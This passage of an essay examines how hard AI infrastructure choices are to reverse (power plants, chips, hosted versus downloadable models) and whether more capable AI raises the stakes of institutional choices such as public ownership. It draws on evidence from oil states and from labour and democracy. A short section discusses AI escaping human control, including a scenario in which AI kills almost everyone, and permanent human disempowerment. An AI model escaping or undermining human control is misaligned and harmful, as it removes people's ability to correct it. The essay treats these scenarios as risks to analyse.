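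| | Hard to reverse | Easier to change |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The location and its demand for power | The computers inside and what they do |
| Power | New power stations and long contracts | When a site uses power, if its connection allows this |
| Chips | Dependence on a few factories and on one maker's software | The chips themselves, which age within years |
| Models on a company's servers | Customers' reliance on them | The model, which the company can alter or withdraw |
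| Downloadable models | Their release | Which model people use next |

Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, ranks first among operating AI data centres in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, at about 946 megawatts. Running at full power all year, it would use about as much electricity as three quarters of a million American homes. The building itself is a small commitment. xAI put the first Colossus in a disused appliance factory, which someone else could presumably reuse.

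The power supply is a much bigger commitment. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner is restarting for the purpose. In 2025, regulators in Louisiana let the utility Entergy build three gas-fired power stations for a Meta data centre. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, but gas plants normally run for 30 or more. If Meta leaves when its contract ends, Entergy's other customers may have to pay for the plants, and the state will have a strong reason to find another large electricity user.

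Governments have the most influence before a site connects to the grid. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, which can delay data centres that still need approval but does not affect those already running. Similarly, a Texas law passed in 2025 requires very large electricity users to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency, but only if they connect after 2025.

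Chips cost more but are replaced sooner. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of data centre costs $50–60 billion, with about $35 billion going to Nvidia. By that estimate, more than half of the cost is for equipment that wears out or becomes outdated within years. Meta's accounts assume its servers last five and a half years. If, for example, a government required all new chips to report their location, most chips in use would probably do so within about six years, or sooner if companies kept buying more each year.

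The railway gauge stayed the same after all the original rails and wheels had been replaced, and something similar could happen with chips. Programmers have written AI software for Nvidia's CUDA system since 2007, so a company replacing its old Nvidia chips has a good reason to buy from Nvidia again. The largest developers can avoid this. Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to use up to a million of them. A university department with a few servers and no spare engineers has much less freedom to switch.

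The factories that make the chips are even harder to replace. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. A government that wants its own supply of chips by 2031 therefore has to start well before it knows how much it will need them.

### Renting a model or keeping a copy

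Most people use the best AI models through the developer's servers. The developer can then correct a dangerous fault for everyone at once, but it can also take the model away, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. The developer can easily end this arrangement, while customers sometimes find it very hard to leave. Changing suppliers may take only a few lines of code, since many companies accept requests in the same format, though the customer still has to test whether the new model does the job. A business that has dismissed the people who used to do the work is in a worse position, because it depends on having a model from one supplier or another.

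If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run the model. Customers no longer depend on the developer, but nobody can recall the copies. A model that helps criminals hack will keep that ability, although defences may improve.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were about three months behind the best models overall. The gap was still clear a year later. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its downloadable MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of the other downloadable models in its comparison. (A difference in points doesn't show how many months behind a model is.)

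What a government gains by restricting a model on a company's servers depends partly on how soon a similar model can be downloaded. If that takes three months, the restriction delays access to such a model by about three months. The delay could be longer if the downloadable model needs a large data centre to run, because officials can find large data centres.

Jedlička expects early decisions about openness, training data and safety methods to leave "foundational imprints" on later models, but doesn't estimate how long these would last. Developers replace their models every few months and can change their methods each time, so these decisions are probably easier to reverse than the decision to build a power station. They would be harder to reverse if developers trained new models on the output of old ones, because the new models could inherit mistakes and biases.

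### Deciding before anyone knows enough

Dafoe advises anyone about to invest heavily in infrastructure to ask whether it will make other paths harder to take. The advice is sensible, but people often can't tell. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, wrote in 1980 that while a technology is easy to change, people don't know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, changing it has become expensive. Early railway builders would have needed to predict traffic fifty years ahead to choose their gauges well.

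People can still pay to keep their options open. Suppose, with invented figures, that equipment for cutting a data centre's power in an emergency costs $1 million during construction and $10 million afterwards. Installing it early is worthwhile if the chance of needing it later is more than one in ten, so nobody has to predict the emergency itself. The owner may still refuse to pay if a blackout would mostly harm other people. A state can make the equipment a condition of connecting to the grid, but the owner has much less reason to agree once the site is connected.

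## Whether greater capability raises the stakes of institutional choice

A choice can become more important while the people who care about it lose influence over it. For example, a state has less power over a data centre's owner once the centre is running, even if it needs that power more by then. Much the same could happen with other choices about AI. People who reject technological determinism often add, usually as encouragement, that more capable machines make institutions matter more, but this doesn't mean that institutions will have more influence.

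To state the thesis exactly, let V(C, I) be the value of the outcome for some group when AI has capability C and institutions I are in force. The stakes of choosing between institutions I₁ and I₂ are

S(C) = V(C, I₁) − V(C, I₂),

and the thesis is that S grows with C. (This notation doesn't come from the literature. It serves here only to make the claim precise.)

In the hundred-person economy used earlier to compare forms of ownership, a non-owner earns 0.6 before AI if private owners hold all the capital, and 0.8 if a public fund holds half. After AI, those incomes become 0.4 and 1.2, so the difference that ownership makes to a non-owner's income rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

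The example assumes that AI cuts wages, which it may not do. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) models a competitive economy and estimates that labour's share of income in twelve industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages. If that is right, a technology that reduced labour's share could raise wages. The stakes would still grow, because the fund pays each person half of capital's income per head, whatever the wage. If total wages rose from 60 to 80 as output doubled to 200, capital would earn 120, up from 40, and the stakes would triple from 0.2 to 0.6.

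The stakes are less certain to grow when measured as a percentage of income. With a wage of *w*, the fund raises a non-owner's income by *k*/(2*w*), which is about 33% before AI and 200% afterwards. If wages and income from capital had both doubled, the fund would still have added only about 33%. So in percentage terms, greater capability raises the stakes here only if capital's share of income rises. An extra unit of income usually matters less to people as they get richer, so someone who expects AI to make everyone rich could reasonably think ownership will matter less than it does now.

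People can also lose things other than income. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay prosperous but have little say over where the economy goes. Work also has value apart from pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if they could leave it and receive a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. A fund that replaced these people's wages would still leave them worse off, and the example doesn't include that loss.

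### Stakes and leverage

Leverage is how far a given group can change which institutional choice a society makes. Suppose, with invented figures, that before AI the stakes for each non-owner are 0.2, and a campaign by non-owners would raise the chance of creating the fund by 20 percentage points. The expected gain to each of them is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. After AI the stakes are 0.8, but the campaign adds only 4 points, perhaps because strikes no longer work. The expected gain is then 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, a fifth less than before, even though the stakes are four times as high. High stakes therefore don't show that the people affected can still make the choice.

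The stakes rise for opponents too, since the fund would cost each owner four times as much after AI as before.

When ordinary people lose leverage, others may gain it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe says that at pivotal moments in history a lot depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room. He gives this as a reason for joining Google DeepMind, where he can advise its leaders. His reasoning makes sense for someone with that kind of access, but people without it have more reason to act before a pivotal moment comes.

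An early campaign can benefit non-owners later, when the economy is much richer. If they win the fund before AI, and it has a chance *q* of surviving AI's arrival, their expected gain afterwards is 0.8 × 0.20 × *q* = 0.16*q*, which is more than 0.032 whenever *q* is above one in five. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, similarly argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a government that later loses this incentive can repeal the tax.

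Workers may also lose leverage before AI can do their work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills as soon as they think automation is coming. If young people don't train as translators because they expect AI to take over, those who remain will have fewer colleagues to organise with, even if AI performs worse than expected.

The survey by Jacobs gives some idea of how people react while they still have jobs. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system is rigged, especially if they valued work for more than its pay. A campaign for new institutions could recruit these disaffected workers. But earlier research he reviews found that workers exposed to automation often turned to right-wing populist parties, many of which don't support more redistribution.

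### AI that escapes control

If AI escapes human control, institutions may stop mattering. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI kills almost everyone, and a public fund could not help the people it killed. On this view, the stakes of institutional choice grow with capability up to some threshold and then drop to zero.

But institutions can affect whether people lose control in the first place. Suppose that strict rules on testing and release leave a 10% chance of disaster and lax rules leave a 30% chance. The more people stand to gain from AI that stays under control, the more that 20-point difference matters. The thesis can therefore still be true of choices made before the threshold.

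How much those choices matter depends on how hard AI is to control. If control is so hard that the chance of disaster is 98% under strict rules and 99% under lax ones, the rules change the risk by only one percentage point. The same is true if control is so easy that the chances are 1% and 2%. The rules matter most if the problem is difficult but extra time and care would help. Amodei and Lifland both seem to think that is the case, although they disagree about how much time researchers need.

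People could also survive the loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which they remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. Its definition of permanent disempowerment also requires that people have no realistic way of ever regaining that influence. A country that hands its tax office to an AI system doesn't meet this condition if parliament can still dismiss the system and enough officials still know how to collect taxes. Keeping those officials would look wasteful in every year that nothing went wrong, so parliament would probably have to require it by law.

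### Rulers and employers who don't need people

States have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains much of what citizens get in return, because a government that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government also needs people to carry out its orders, and they can refuse. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

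In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago, the critic of Mechanize quoted earlier, and Rudolf Laine examine what would happen if this need disappeared. The title refers to the incentives that would lead powerful people to invest in AI instead of in other people once AI can do those people's work. Employers have the same incentives as governments. Silicon Valley companies, for example, have offered programmers free meals and laundry because programmers were hard to replace.

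Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They expect governments to look more like Saudi Arabia's as AI companies pay a larger share of taxes. The source of a government's revenue is a useful but imperfect warning sign, since Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and looks after its people well.

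The argument is mainly about citizens' leverage. If a government does not need its citizens, they need legal protection more but have less power to obtain it. Unless every such government would neglect its people, whatever institutions it started with, the argument does not count against the claim that greater capability raises the stakes of institutional choice.

Pensions are a reason to doubt that people would lose government support if their labour were no longer needed. Governments don't need pensioners' labour, yet pensions are among the largest items in rich countries' budgets, partly because pensioners vote. But younger voters expect to need pensions too, and governments still depend on their work. If AI did all the work, governments would lose that reason to heed younger voters, and pensioners would have less power to protect their pensions by voting.

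### What oil did to governments

Countries that live off oil are the nearest thing to a test of this argument, because their governments can earn money without most of their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar income from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, slightly over $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. (*Position* includes Oman in a list of oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

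The comparison supports the view that greater capability raises the stakes of institutional choice, since how the two countries were governed made an enormous difference even though neither ruler relied much on his people's work. It gives less reason for optimism about people's leverage over their rulers. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, argue that rulers of such countries mainly want to stay in power and set policy according to the threats they see. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took over in 1970 during a rebellion, so he had reason to fear his people even if he didn't need their labour. Drago warns that automated repression could remove that reason too.

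Researchers disagree about whether oil generally holds back democracy. Simple comparisons between countries can make an effect look like a cause. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) summarises work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and poor institutions make countries dependent on resources, for instance because few other industries can survive those conditions. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, addresses such problems by following each country over time, using data going back to 1800, so that permanent differences between countries don't distort the result. They found no sign that resource wealth held back democracy.

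Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that this was true only until the 1970s. As late as 1949, only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person in 2007 dollars, and until the late 1960s a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. After 1980, countries below the $100 level became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it. When the dividing line was set at $500, the rate was five times as high for the countries below it.

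Haber and Menaldo also noted that most resource-reliant countries had become more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross replied that these countries should be compared with countries without oil, which democratized much more.

Their explanation suggests that public ownership of AI could make an autocracy more secure. Oil held back democracy mainly after authoritarian governments took over the profits that had gone to private companies. If AI works the same way, a state fund could strengthen an autocracy even though it makes non-owners richer in the hundred-person example. One remedy, which economists have proposed for oil, would be to pay the income to citizens first and let the government tax it, so that it still has to ask them for money. This would help only while the government respected its citizens' property, which it would have less reason to do if machines staffed its army.

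The evidence also covers autocracies better than democracies, because Andersen and Ross studied countries that might have become democratic. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided this. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. But Norwegians still work, and about 70% of their government's revenue comes from other sources. No democracy has yet had a government that could manage without its people's work. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil because it could also replace people in the army and the civil service, and because it doesn't run out, so rulers would never have to develop other industries.

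### Workers and the vote

If people have influence because others need their work, democracy should advance most where workers can cause the most disruption by stopping work. The sociologist Adaner Usmani describes his test of this idea in *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology, 2019). He measured workers' power by the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, in dozens of countries over much of the modern period. Other things being equal, countries became more democratic as that share grew. A strong landlord class held democracy back.

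Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig collected data on the social make-up of movements against governments around the world between 1900 and 2006. Their study, *Who Revolts?*, found that movements led to democracy more often when industrial workers dominated them, and this result held up well when the researchers allowed for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. Their *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019) describes the findings for general readers.

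A need for labour can even change the minds of people with reason to oppose democracy. According to *Landowners and Democracy*, landowners who were short of workers had more to lose by intimidating them at elections and were more likely to support the secret ballot.

These studies give some support to the argument about lost leverage, but researchers can't assign factories to countries at random, and industrial towns also had newspapers and schools, which may have helped bring about democracy. The studies are also mostly about how people won democracy, and keeping it may be easier. Evelyne Huber and John Stephens, who co-wrote a well-known book on the working class and democracy, stress in the newsletter Democracy and Autocracy that the book was about the industrial age. Since the 1970s the share of people who work in factories and mines has fallen in most rich countries, and nearly all of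 those countries are still democracies. Political rights can evidently outlast the jobs that helped people win them, at least while employers need the same people for other work.

### Laws that arrive too late

Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt. Until regulators catch up, existing law favours AI over human workers, because employers must follow wage and safety rules when they hire people but have few such obligations when they use AI.

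Institutions might respond to the pressure by taking people out of institutional decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen. Once AI makes decisions quickly, human deliberation seems too slow. Officials delegate more decisions, lose the ability to judge for themselves, and eventually can't challenge the AI's decisions. Each step is plausible but not inevitable. For example, an agency could keep its staff in practice by having them decide a random tenth of cases without AI.

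Slow legislation does the most harm when a law specifies a level of technology. California's dismissal law took 22 months. If some measure of AI's ability doubled every six months, it would grow by a factor of nearly 13 in that time, and a threshold chosen at the start would be out of date by the end. But many rules don't need such a threshold. The Californian law covers any automated system that an employer relies on to dismiss staff, however capable it is. A fund that owns half of all capital receives half of the income from it, whether output doubles or grows tenfold, without legislators having to update anything.

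Legislatures can also act quickly. In March 2020, the US Congress approved about $2 trillion of emergency spending two weeks after the President declared a national emergency over COVID-19. But laws written that fast tend to leave many decisions to officials, so the public may have little influence over the details. AI might help large groups deliberate and agree faster. Drago and Laine hope it will, but they expect AI to replace workers before such tools are ready.

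### Societies that cannot compete

Going by Barnett and colleagues' argument, competition may force countries to adopt similar institutions. Good institutions could then lead to far better outcomes than bad ones without anyone being able to choose the good ones.

*The Intelligence Curse* presents a model of this from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues. In the model, a new technology makes new kinds of society possible, but only those strong enough to withstand their rivals last. In the following invented example, a society survives if it is at least 80% as strong as the strongest alternative.

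| | Strength before AI | Welfare before AI | Strength after AI | Welfare after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open society | 10 | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| Harsh society | 7 | 3 | 30 | 4 |

Before AI, only the open society survives. AI doubles that society's strength and welfare, but it strengthens the harsh society so much more that only the harsh one survives. The stakes, measured as the welfare gap between the two societies, rise from 5 to 12, yet people end up with a welfare of 4, down from 8 before AI.

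Metal weapons may have had effects like this in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so it armed a small elite who fought from chariots and dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and economic inequality then fell.

The argument is much weaker when good institutions reduce a country's strength only slightly. If the open society could reach a strength of 24 by giving up a quarter of its welfare, it would survive with a welfare of 12, three times that of the harsh society. Countries can also agree to compete less fiercely. If alliances and treaties protected any country with at least 60% of the strongest country's strength, the open society could survive unchanged.

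Institutions can also converge in outline while differing in important ways. *The Intelligence Curse* summarises the work of the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal. That is some evidence of convergence, but a hierarchical farming society could include both free peasants and slaves, and the difference mattered to both.

### How institutions change the technology

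The stakes thesis compares institutions at the same level of capability. But institutions also affect how quickly capability arrives, for example through taxes on equipment or limits on training. If capability is C₁ under institutions I₁ and C₂ under I₂, the difference between the outcomes is

V(C₁, I₁) − V(C₂, I₂) = [V(C₁, I₁) − V(C₁, I₂)] + [V(C₁, I₂) − V(C₂, I₂)].

The first bracket is the effect of the institutions with the technology held fixed, and the second is the effect of the change in technology.

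Suppose creating the public fund in the hundred-person economy delays AI by ten years. During those years a non-owner earns 0.8, compared with 0.4 if the country had chosen private ownership and already had AI. Half of the difference comes from the fund (0.8 − 0.6) and half from the delay (0.6 − 0.4). But once the fund exists, non-owners want AI to arrive, because it will raise their income from 0.8 to 1.2. Under private ownership they have reason to resist it, because it will lower their income from 0.6 to 0.4. Ownership can therefore affect political support for developing AI.

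Institutions also influence what kind of AI companies build. Drago argues that companies have more incentive to make tools that help workers while ordinary people can still afford them. If automation took away many people's incomes first, that market would shrink, and such tools might become too expensive to develop. A hospital that buys AI now to assist its nurses helps sustain the market. If it waits until it has replaced most of its nurses, companies may no longer make tools for those who remain.
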